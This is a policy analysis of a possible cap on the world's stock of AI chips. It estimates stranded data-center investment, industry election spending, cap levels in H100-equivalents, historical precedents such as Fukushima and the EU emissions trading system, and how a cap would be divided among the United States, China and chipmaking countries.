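In June 2026 the research firm Bernstein classified 38 gigawatts of data-center capacity as stranded, according to Live in the Future, two and a half times the 15 gigawatts that the site gives for all data centers operating in the United States. Bernstein was counting projects in the pipeline that local opposition, zoning disputes or regulators had held up. Most of them are plans, so they are not stranded assets in the usual sense.

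Bernstein's figure also includes projects that will move elsewhere, and it may not be purely American. Live in the Future describes the 38 gigawatts as North American, but it also reports that 11% of a pipeline is stranded and that the global pipeline is 338 gigawatts. Eleven percent of 338 is about 37, so the figure could well be global.

The site's own estimate of $380 billion in frozen investment is even less reliable. It assumes a cost of $10 million per megawatt, including computers. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, or $41 million per megawatt. At that rate, 38 gigawatts would cost about $1.6 trillion. Neither figure is a loss, because companies have not spent most of the money. In the four-hall example, canceling the contracted hall cost only 20% of its planned price, and canceling the announced one cost almost nothing.

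The blocked capacity grew by about 46% in a year, from roughly 26 gigawatts. Opposition on that scale can slow the growth of the chip stock without any cap, and it does so before companies have spent much.

### Industry money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent money to influence who would write the rules, mainly through super PACs, which are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

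The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a main donor. It supports light regulation and a single national AI law that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and favors stronger safeguards.

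Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

By autumn the AI super PAC networks had become more cautious. Only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which makes its spending harder to trace.

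Two funds linked to Leading the Future made the largest bet on a competitive race in November, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

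Crypto companies did no better. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses for the side backed by crypto and AI funds in the twelve competitive races decided by November 4. Crypto accounted for $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, so this tally is weak evidence about AI. Democrats also did well generally in the election, and many of the Republicans these funds backed might have lost even without AI money.

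These defeats do not show that the industry would lose a fight over a cap. The AI networks were arguing about rules for AI models, and no cap was on the ballot. They spent 0.0025% as much as the hyperscalers' $3.2 trillion in commitments. If a cap threatened companies with losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, they could easily afford to spend 50 times as much, although after the 2026 results they have little reason to expect that advertising would prevent those losses.

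### Why voters oppose data centers

Opposition to data centers has spread quickly. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed building one in their community, and nearly half were strongly opposed. One tracker has logged about 1,200 public actions against data centers since early 2024.

Voters backed restrictions in nearly all of November's ballot measures, mostly for local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control. Tax breaks also caused anger in Texas, where the exemption for data centers may cost the state $3.3 billion. Texas has courted data centers for years, but its new senator, James Talarico, promised to end the exemption. Its incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on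 the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

Fear of losing jobs is another reason to oppose data centers, and cheaper electricity would not remove it. The Sanders bill quotes the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Workers who believe this have a reason to oppose AI wherever the data centers are.

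On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. A victory would strand less investment than a cap on AI chip stocks would, because the companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

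Opposition to data centers is real, but much of it concerns electricity bills, taxes and location rather than the number of chips. A company could satisfy many local opponents by building its own power plant, paying full taxes or moving to another county. Supporters of a cap could win these voters' support for a moratorium, then lose it once electricity bills stopped rising.

### What local limits leave unknown about an international cap

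Under all of these limits, companies could still build elsewhere. Developers moved from Singapore to Johor, and under the Diffusion rule they would have moved from Johor to the United States. A worldwide cap would leave owners nowhere to build, which would cost them far more than moving, so resistance to it could be much stronger than any seen so far.

An international agreement would also take away one of the industry's best arguments, that a limit at home helps competitors abroad. In 2026 Amodei strongly endorsed attempting a slowdown, provided that other countries joined, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar statement about a pause, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. Companies risk little by making such promises while no agreement exists. The experience of New York and Ireland doesn't show whether companies would keep them, because neither government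 could offer a limit that applied to everyone.

None of these governments made an owner switch off a working AI chip. They restricted permits, grid connections and exports, all of which come before a chip starts running. The Diffusion rule came closest to a cap because it set quotas in computing power, but the United States wrote those quotas for other countries and abandoned them after four months. An international cap would need the consent of the countries it bound, and each could ask for an exemption like the one Maine's governor wanted for Jay.

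## Does waiting make a cap harder to set?

Waiting makes a cap more expensive as long as spending on data centers keeps growing. But the amount at risk could shrink, because AI chips lose value quickly and many investors doubt that all the planned spending will pay off. Companies that expect a cap may also build either faster or more cautiously.

### What gets harder with time

Alphabet's commitments grew nearly eightfold in a year, and each new contract gives another supplier, landlord or lender a reason to oppose a cap. Meanwhile more people come to rely on AI, and AI companies have more money for lobbying.

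In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett has in mind a use limit like that of Scher and colleagues, but most of these developments would also be obstacles to a stock cap.

| Development | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|
| AI companies gain influence | Reversible |
| States refuse international verification | Reversible |
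| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult |
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible |
| Developers create catastrophically dangerous models | Almost impossible |

Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and includes data-center investment in it because investors are counting on continued progress. That rating is Barnett's own judgment, and it seems too pessimistic about the investment itself. A company can write off a data center in a single quarter, whereas a hospital that has reorganized its work around AI might need years to change back.

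The AI industry did poorly in the 2026 elections, which fits the view that companies' influence can be reversed. But Barnett thinks this influence also makes society more dependent on AI and governments more likely to refuse inspections, so its effects could continue after the companies lose influence.

Delay also gives algorithms time to improve, so a government that waits needs a lower cap. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a government that waited a year would have to set the cap at a third of today's stock to hold AI to the capability that today's chips allow. If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, that cap would be a tenth of the chips then running.

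### The claim that a pause is already unaffordable

In *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause*, marcom, an account that promotes the AI services company PalTech, argues that $7.6 trillion of committed infrastructure makes a global pause nearly impossible. The post responds to a statement Anthropic published on June 4, 2026. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as wanting the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to the post, by the time countries could agree on a pause, it will probably cost more than any government would accept.

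The post gives no source for the $7.6 trillion, but the figure matches a scenario in *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs report on spending from 2026 to 2031. Lee and Greenbaum started from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future sales, assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing equipment, and calculated the cost of the buildings and power supply the chips would need.

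Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026) presents the $7.6 trillion as an estimate of future investment, and Lee and Greenbaum state that their analysis is not a forecast. Neither describes the total as money companies have promised to spend. Unlike a sum of signed contracts, the total also depends on assumptions. It falls to about $7.0 trillion if data centers cost $11 million per megawatt instead of $15 million, and rises to $8.2 trillion if they cost $19 million.

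About 90% of the $7.6 trillion would be spent in 2027 or later, and companies could still cancel much of it at little cost. The five hyperscalers have committed $3.2 trillion, less than half as much. Fully compensating owners for a freeze at today's stock might cost about $1 trillion.

Anthropic was also discussing pausing the development of frontier models, which would let data centers keep running existing models. The post argues more convincingly that every new data center creates opponents of a slowdown. That is a reason to expect more resistance each year, but it does not make a pause unaffordable.

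### Why the money at risk could shrink

A chip bought in 2026 will probably have little value left by 2032, with or without a cap. In Lee and Greenbaum's scenario, companies spend $5.1 trillion on computing equipment from 2026 to 2031. If the equipment lasts five years, they will have written off $3.0 trillion by the end of 2031 and have $2.1 trillion left to recover. If it lasts seven years, $2.9 trillion will remain.

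The total at risk falls only if companies spend less on new equipment than their existing equipment loses in value, which a market downturn could force them to do. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030 if companies keep investing at their current pace. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, explains that data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but Gartner expects AI data centers to bring in at most $3.6 trillion.

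*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) argues that overinvestment was a more likely cause of the November 2026 sell-off than fear of regulation, because AI shares were already falling before the election. The Nasdaq's drop on November 5 was its fifth of more than 500 points since mid-October, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). But it was also the largest of the five, and it came just after the election, so fear of regulation probably added to investors' existing doubts.

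A downturn would make a cap easier to set in some ways. Companies would plan fewer data centers, so a given cap would block less investment. Many of the neoclouds that would fight a cap hardest might be gone, since Gartner expects over 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Some AI developers might welcome a cap. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, suggests that a coordinated slowdown could relieve some of their financial pressure, though there is no public evidence that costs motivated their recent calls for one.

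A downturn could also create new obstacles. A government worried about unemployment might rescue data-center companies instead of restricting them, and a slump could make AI seem less urgent. Hyperscalers could buy bankrupt competitors' chips cheaply and become more powerful. If the chips went to many small buyers instead, inspectors would struggle to track them.

Growing fear of AI could matter more than any of these sums. Barnett notes that job losses or misuse of AI could turn the public against further development. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data-center capacity expected in 2028.

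Local bans have so far held up only 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Bernstein's much higher count of blocked capacity also included zoning disputes and regulatory delays. A serious AI accident could produce stronger opposition, and it would alarm people who live nowhere near a data center.

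### The green paradox

Owners who expect a future limit on an activity may do more of it now. For example, Sinn (2015) argues in *The Green Paradox* that climate policy can lead owners of coal, oil and gas to extract their fuel faster.

An oil owner can sell a barrel now and invest the profit, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. Suppose the profit would be $50 today or $81 in ten years. At 5% interest, the two are worth the same. If the owner expects climate policy to reduce the later profit by $20, waiting is worth less than $38 in today's money, so the owner does better by selling now.

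The paradox depends on the timing of the policy. Owners hurry to extract oil only if the present value of the loss they expect per barrel grows over time. A tax that starts immediately and rises no faster than the interest rate gives them no reason to hurry.

Sinn's evidence is fairly weak. Germany has less than 2% of the world's lignite but accounts for 17% of production, which Sinn attributes to mine owners' fear of the Green Party. Sinn also points to low oil prices but accepts that political tension in the Middle East may have led owners there to sell early. Some models predict the opposite. *The Green Paradox and Learning-by-Doing in the Renewable Energy Sector* finds that a future carbon tax can reduce emissions today if each extra tonne of fuel costs more to extract and clean energy gets cheaper with experience.

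Chipmakers have a similar reason to sell quickly, because a cap would sharply reduce their future sales. Nvidia's gross margin on data-center chips is roughly 75%, so it could afford large price cuts before a cap. But cutting prices would not add many sales, because demand for AI chips already exceeds supply and each chip has to be manufactured, unlike oil, which is already in the ground.

### Rushing to qualify for an exemption

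Buyers have a different reason to hurry. If a cap exempts existing chips, a company that buys chips before the cap takes effect gets the right to keep using them.

Suppose a cap would exempt every chip a company owns on a certain date. The company plans to buy a chip a year from now, when the price will have fallen from $40,000 to about $27,000. Buying it now costs $13,000 more. If the cap takes effect, scarcity adds $4,000 a year to the chip's rent for five years, or $20,000 in total. Ignoring interest and any rent the chip earns in the meantime, buying early pays off if the company thinks a cap is more than 65% likely.

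China's solar industry shows how large such a rush can be. The government ended guaranteed prices for new solar projects on June 1, 2025, but largely spared projects that connected to the grid before then. Developers installed about 93 gigawatts in May and only about 14 in June. However, solar panels were plentiful and are quick to install.

Texas data-center developers may be starting a similar rush, though so far only for permits. In August 2026 the state paused grid applications for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. It has now restarted the process, and developers are hurrying to get approval before Gina Hinojosa becomes governor on January 19, according to *Texas Races to Unfreeze 1,800 Data Center Projects as Developers Rush Permits* (BigGo Finance, 2026). *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that regulators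 still took 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the governor ordered the pause.

A rush for permits is weak evidence of how much companies will build. Permits cost little compared with data centers, and audits in Texas found that projects used less than half of their approved capacity at peak.

Companies would find it much harder to rush actual construction. They have already reserved much of the coming years' chip production. Lee and Greenbaum describe long waits for grid connections, transformers and turbines, as well as a shortage of specialized workers, and *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports similar holdups. Credit is also scarcer. AI companies' borrowing fell by 80% between June and September 2026, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). With a year's notice of a cap, companies could probably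 do little more than finish halls they had already started, but three years' notice would allow a much larger rush.

Governments might face fewer financial limits than companies. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips to keep using AI without monitoring. That could undermine a cap more than a rush by companies would, because inspectors might never find the chips.

### When a warning slows investment

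A company that expects a cap without an exemption has reason to be more cautious. If it thinks the cap will arrive in three years, a chip that repays its cost in a year and a half is still worth buying, but a 20-year electricity contract probably is not. The company would look for shorter leases and clauses that let it leave if the law changes. Landlords and lenders would charge more for that risk, and some projects would no longer be worth building.

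Reactions to the November 2026 elections suggest that caution can outweigh the urge to build quickly. In *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, Oreskovic (2026) reports that the analyst Dan Ives now expects growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He also expects companies to drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States. Ives made these predictions during a sell-off, and tighter credit may explain part of the change.

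Some investment may move abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was considering whether it needed to build outside the United States. Sinn describes a similar problem in climate policy, where fuel that some countries stop burning becomes cheaper for the rest.

### When the money at risk would peak

The effect of waiting depends heavily on how fast companies keep investing. Suppose they spend $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026, roughly in line with Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Suppose also that two thirds of this goes to chips that lose their value evenly over five years, and the rest to buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. If spending doubled every year from 2022, companies would have spent a total of $1.9 trillion by the end of 2026, close to the $1.8 trillion estimate in Open Magazine's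 *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026).

The table shows how much of their spending owners have not yet recovered at the end of each year.

| Spending after 2026 | 2026 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 20% a year | $1.7tn | $3.6tn | $4.6tn | $5.8tn | $8.8tn | None while growth continues |
| Grows 5% a year | $1.7tn | $3.1tn | $3.7tn | $4.2tn | $5.0tn | None while growth continues |
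| Falls 20% a year | $1.7tn | $2.4tn | $2.5tn | $2.4tn | $2.0tn | 2029 |

Even if spending falls by 20% a year, the total value of chips, buildings and power equipment keeps rising until 2029, because at first companies still add more value than their existing equipment loses. The value of the chips peaks in 2028, and that of the buildings and power equipment peaks in 2032. The total doesn't fall back to its 2026 level until 2034.

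Owners would lose these amounts, minus salvage value, if a cap shut down everything. A cap that froze the chip stock at its existing level would mainly strand unfinished halls and contracts, so its cost would depend on how much companies had recently ordered. If investment fell, a freeze could become cheaper within a year or two, even while shutting down working data centers was still getting more expensive.

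## At what level could a cap be set?

If a government capped AI chips below the number now running, some working chips would have to sit idle. A cap above everything companies have announced would have no effect for years. A cap high enough to honor every binding contract would probably be four to five times today's stock, which may be too high to serve its purpose.

### How many AI chips exist today

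Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12–16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total sold had tripled that year, so about 13 million were sold in 2025 alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chipmakers would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and total sales would reach about 50 million by early December.

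If chips take three months to install, about 40 million H100-equivalents are running. Epoch AI's sales estimates are usually uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and installation times vary, so the true number could be from 25 to 60 million.

Data on individual sites lead to a similar estimate. Epoch AI lists 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts. Its *Methodology* estimates that they hold 46% of the world's running AI capacity, which would put the world total at about 34 gigawatts. The five largest sites have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and the same ratio worldwide would give about 37 million. This is a weak check, because Epoch AI used its own chip sales data to calculate the 46%.

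### Five possible levels

Companies mostly disclose future investment in dollars, so estimating the higher cap levels requires converting dollars into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, each gigawatt will support about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year from now and 2.2 million in two years.

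The largest technology companies have spent roughly $540 billion on data centers and servers that are not yet in service. If they have paid 60% of the cost, as in the example of the half-built hall, the finished projects will cost $900 billion in total. Adding other owners in proportion to their share of computing power raises this to about $1.3 trillion, enough for 33 gigawatts of data centers. That would add 37–50 million H100-equivalents to the stock.

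Contracts are harder to convert into a number of chips because they also cover electricity and decades of rent. If half of the hyperscalers' $3.2 trillion in contracts pays for new computing capacity, that half and the $540 billion already spent would together buy 56 gigawatts. With chips from 2028, that is about 120 million H100-equivalents, which would bring the stock to 160 million. Including other companies in proportion would raise the stock to 210 million but count some projects twice, so the table uses 180 million.

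For announced plans, the Goldman Sachs scenario described earlier has about $6.8 trillion of spending from 2027 to 2031. That would pay for 180 gigawatts, or 400–550 million H100-equivalents depending on when the chips arrive.

| Level of the cap | H100-equivalents (rough range) | Multiple of today's stock | Possible loss | When the stock would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the installed stock | 20m (13–30m) | 0.5 | $1.4tn | Already passed |
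| Installed stock | 40m (25–60m) | 1 | $1.0tn | Now |
| Plus projects under construction | 85m (60–120m) | 2 | $0.6tn | Autumn 2027 |
| Plus all binding contracts | 180m (130–250m) | 4.5 | Small | Mid-2028 |
| Announced plans | 500m (300–800m) | 12 | Close to none | Second half of 2029 |

The losses come from the earlier estimate of full compensation, before subtracting scarcity rent or the salvage value of chips that owners have to switch off. The ranges are judgments, not statistical intervals. The two highest levels are somewhat overstated because many of today's chips will have worn out by the time the last orders arrive in the early 2030s.

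The dates assume that new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, implies a world stock of roughly 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, which is close to this trend. If the stock only doubled each year, it would reach the three highest levels in early 2028, early 2029 and mid-2030.

### What each level would restrain

A cap at half the installed stock would only return the world's chip stock to its level in about March 2026, but it would create the broadest opposition. Hyperscalers would have to switch off chips that earn money, their customers would lose services they already use, and the chips' owners would have the strongest legal claims to compensation.

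Even this cap might not prevent the most dangerous training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projects that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents by about the end of 2027. A stock of 20 million would be enough for eight such runs at once if developers outbid everyone else for the chips. A stock cap makes large training runs more expensive, but ruling them out would require a limit on how chips are used.

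A cap at the installed stock would divide the industry. Owners of running chips could earn more from them because computing power would be scarce, while chipmakers, neoclouds with chips on order and lenders to half-built sites would probably lead the resistance. The cap would limit total computing power immediately, but it would constrain leading AI developers only later. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. Under the cap, both could grow at that rate for about a year by taking over capacity from others. Anthropic, for example, has already agreed to rent a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI.

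If the cap were also high enough to include projects under construction, most builders and their lenders would recover their money. Opposition would shift to suppliers with long-term orders, landlords whose leases have not begun, and power companies building for later demand. The chip stock could double before the cap had any effect, though on current trends doubling would take less than a year.

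If the cap were high enough to cover all binding contracts, few companies could complain that a government had broken a deal. Chipmakers would still object because their sales would collapse once they had filled existing orders. The cap would not restrain growth until about mid-2028, and algorithms would improve in the meantime. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a stock 4.5 times today's could by then do as much as about 26 times today's stock could with today's algorithms.

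A cap set at the level of announced plans would strand almost no investment and would face little organized resistance, except from companies that feared a later government would lower it. It would also have almost no effect before 2029, and none if the boom ended before then.

### The argument that contracts set a floor

The case for treating existing contracts as a practical floor for the cap is mainly political. A lower cap would cause a definite loss for the counterparty to every binding contract, such as a memory maker or a landlord with a construction loan. Legislators also dislike appearing to punish companies for deals that were legal when signed. The limits on data centers that have taken effect in New York, Singapore and Ireland all spared projects under way.

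If this argument is right, companies can raise the lowest cap that honors every contract by signing more of them. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by almost $500 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If half of that buys computing capacity, Alphabet alone raised that minimum by about 14 million H100-equivalents in three months, a third of what is running worldwide.

But the estimated losses rise gradually as the cap falls, without a jump at the level of existing contracts. Lowering the cap from 180 million to 85 million H100-equivalents would cost about $7,000 for each one removed. The cost would be about $9,000 each from 85 million to 40 million, and about $18,000 each, before salvage value, from 40 million to 20 million. Canceling contracts is therefore the cheapest way to lower a cap.

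American law would probably not require compensation for most canceled contracts either. A government willing to pay could set a cap well below the contract level, and some cap designs would make this cheaper still. The contract level is better seen as the point where organized resistance begins than as a floor.

### When governments accepted large losses

Governments have imposed heavy losses on owners after a shock. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to shut down. It agreed to pay the owners ten years later.

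Japan went further, largely without a law requiring closures. Its reactors stopped for routine inspections, and after the accident local governments and the public would not accept restarts. All of the roughly 50 remaining reactors were offline by May 2012. Utilities spent tens of billions of dollars a year on imported fuel to replace the lost output. Some reactors have since restarted, but owners have permanently closed more than 20 of the original 54, including those at Fukushima.

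The Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia to Germany is an even closer parallel to a finished data center that may not open. It cost about $11 billion and was complete when Germany halted its certification on February 22, 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The pipeline never carried gas to customers. Several European energy companies had helped finance it and wrote off their loans.

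These losses were much smaller than the roughly $1 trillion that a freeze of the chip stock might cost. The COVID-19 pandemic is the main recent example on a larger scale. Governments closed much of the economy in spring 2020, and US output fell by about 8% in a single quarter. Congress approved about $2.2 trillion of relief in March alone, more than twice the cost of fully compensating owners for a freeze. But officials expected the closures to be short, whereas a cap on AI chips might last for decades. Most businesses could also reopen after the closures with their assets intact.

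The examples suggest that governments respect the contract floor in ordinary politics but can go below it within days of a disaster. In each case the danger had become obvious, and governments could buy replacement energy or promise that the restrictions would end. An AI accident might produce a similar reaction, especially if it had clearly required a large number of chips. If a single badly supervised model caused the accident, a government might restrict that kind of model rather than the chip stock.

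Supporters of a cap cannot plan on a disaster, and the harm they most fear could be irreversible. They could still prepare for a smaller disaster by deciding how to count chips and compensate owners. Otherwise, a frightened government might choose a poor limit because it was the only one ready.

### Caps that turned out too loose

A government that bases a cap on companies' own forecasts to avoid contract losses also risks using forecasts that are too high, as happened when the European Union capped carbon dioxide emissions. In the first phase of the EU's Emissions Trading System, from 2005 to 2007, power plants and factories needed a permit for every tonne they emitted, and national governments gave out nearly all the permits free. Governments lacked verified data for most sites, so they relied heavily on figures from the companies and on optimistic forecasts of growth.

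The first verified data, in spring 2006, showed that companies had received about 4% more permits than they needed for 2005. The price of a permit fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. By 2007 it was close to zero, because companies could not save their surplus for the next phase.

Economists have estimated that the system reduced emissions by a few percent, so part of the surplus came from reductions that the system caused. For the second phase, the European Commission had verified data and cut the limits that governments proposed by about 10%. A recession then lowered emissions, and a large surplus built up again.

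The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, produced surplus permits for a different reason. It set most countries' limits relative to their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much per year in 2008–2012 as they had in 1990, although their industries had shrunk drastically after the Soviet Union collapsed. Critics called the unused permits "hot air". By the end of 2012, the surplus across all countries was about 13 billion tonnes, nearly three times the EU's yearly emissions.

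Negotiators had reason to tolerate the surplus, because generous limits helped keep Russia in the Kyoto Protocol. The treaty needed enough large emitters to take effect, and after the United States withdrew in 2001 it could not do so without Russia. The United States and China would have similar bargaining power over a treaty on AI chips, because it would mean little if either stayed out.

A small surplus would matter less for AI chips than it did for carbon dioxide, because the chip stock grows by 4% in about two weeks at its present rate. A cap at the level of announced plans, however, would leave room for twelve times today's stock. If investment slumped, even a moderately loose cap might not restrain anyone for years, as happened in Europe after the recession.

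Companies have often built more AI capacity than analysts expected, so forecasts are not always too high. But a company would have good reason to exaggerate if its forecast determined how many chips it was allowed to own. Data centers in Texas have approval for far more power than they use, even without a cap to encourage inflated requests.

### How computing power divides between countries

The United States has most of the world's AI chips on any measure, but China's share depends on what analysts count. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' ownership at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a Chinese share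 of 15%, but only among the large systems in its dataset.

Negotiators would have to decide whether a chip counts toward the cap of the country where it is located or the country where its owner is based. The chips in an American-owned data center in Malaysia, for example, could count against either country's limit. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish location from ownership across the whole AI industry and note that neither alone gives a government control.

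If 40 million H100-equivalents are running and Epoch AI's shares by location apply, the United States has 29 million, China has 4 million and other countries have 7 million. The table compares three ways of dividing a cap. In the first, the United States and China split their current combined total equally, and other countries keep what they have.

| Place | Running now | Equal caps for the US and China | 25% cut everywhere | Freeze at current shares |
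|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29m | Shuts down 12.5m | Shuts down 7m | Keeps 29m |
| China | 4m | May add 12.5m | Shuts down 1m | Keeps 4m |
| Other countries | 7m | Keep 7m | Shut down 2m | Keep 7m |

Under equal caps, only the United States would have to idle chips that are already running. At today's cost of about $35,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power supply, the idled capacity would have cost more than $400 billion to build. American owners could recover much of that by selling chips to China, but US export controls exist to prevent such sales.

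China could not fill its allowance on its own. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia supplies two thirds of the 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026, Huawei would need about 14 years at its present output to make 12.5 million, and its first chips would wear out long before then.

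A 25% cut in every country looks fairer but would still fall mostly on the United States, which would idle about $250 billion of capacity compared with $35 billion in China. China might still object more strongly, because it would have to close scarce data centers and remain at a seven-to-one disadvantage.

A freeze at current shares would strand no running chips. American companies would bear most of the loss on unfinished projects and contracts, because they have made most of the known commitments. China would lose little money but give up the chance to catch up.

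That chance may be small. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of computing power has been falling, and it expects Huawei's output to drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, half of all the computing power China has running. A freeze could therefore suit China better than a continued race, unless its leaders expect to overcome the export controls.

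The American side has the opposite concern. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. Anyone who shares that view will see an early freeze as giving up a lead that is still growing. They might prefer a cap that includes American contracts, because honoring them would widen the gap with China.

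### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have fewer AI chips to switch off but would lose much of the income they earn from making new ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and that two of the three main suppliers of their memory are South Korean. Taiwan's and South Korea's losses would depend mainly on the worldwide total of chips allowed, rather than on how the United States and China divided it.

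Under a freeze at 40 million H100-equivalents, replacing chips every five years would eventually require about 8 million a year, a quarter of 2026 sales. Replacement demand would be far lower at first. Equal caps could soften the drop in sales if China filled its allowance with new chips, but the 12.5 million it would buy is only about four or five months of production at the 2026 rate. If China bought used American chips instead, Taiwan and South Korea would gain nothing from those sales.

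Both would have bargaining power because a cap is much easier to enforce at a few factories than at thousands of data centers. They could demand money or a guaranteed share of replacement orders in return for cooperating. Taiwan has less leverage than its importance suggests, because China claims the island and would oppose giving it a separate seat in treaty negotiations.

### Planned capacity as a bargaining claim

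Countries could also argue over chips that do not exist yet. Suppose negotiators agree to cap the United States and China at a combined 80 million H100-equivalents, divided in proportion to planned capacity. If the United States plans 350 million and China plans 50 million, they receive 70 million and 10 million. But if China first announces plans for another 100 million, its allowance rises to 24 million and the American one falls to 56 million, without China building anything. Both countries would therefore have a reason to exaggerate their plans.

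Other governments would struggle to test these claims. Satellites can detect cleared land, cooling equipment and power substations, but images of an empty field show little about what a company will build there. Epoch AI includes planned data centers only after construction has started, so its data extends only two or three years ahead. Even then, plans can change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of a large site in Wisconsin.

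China's plans are especially hard to check from outside. Federal Reserve staff (2026) left China out of their chart of planned AI clusters through 2030 because they had too little information. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts 86 large AI data centers from Epoch AI's data, includes only three in China and attributes this to the limits of open sources. American companies disclose more, but signed contracts are not a reliable measure of planned chips either, since companies can cancel them or use them to pay for something else.

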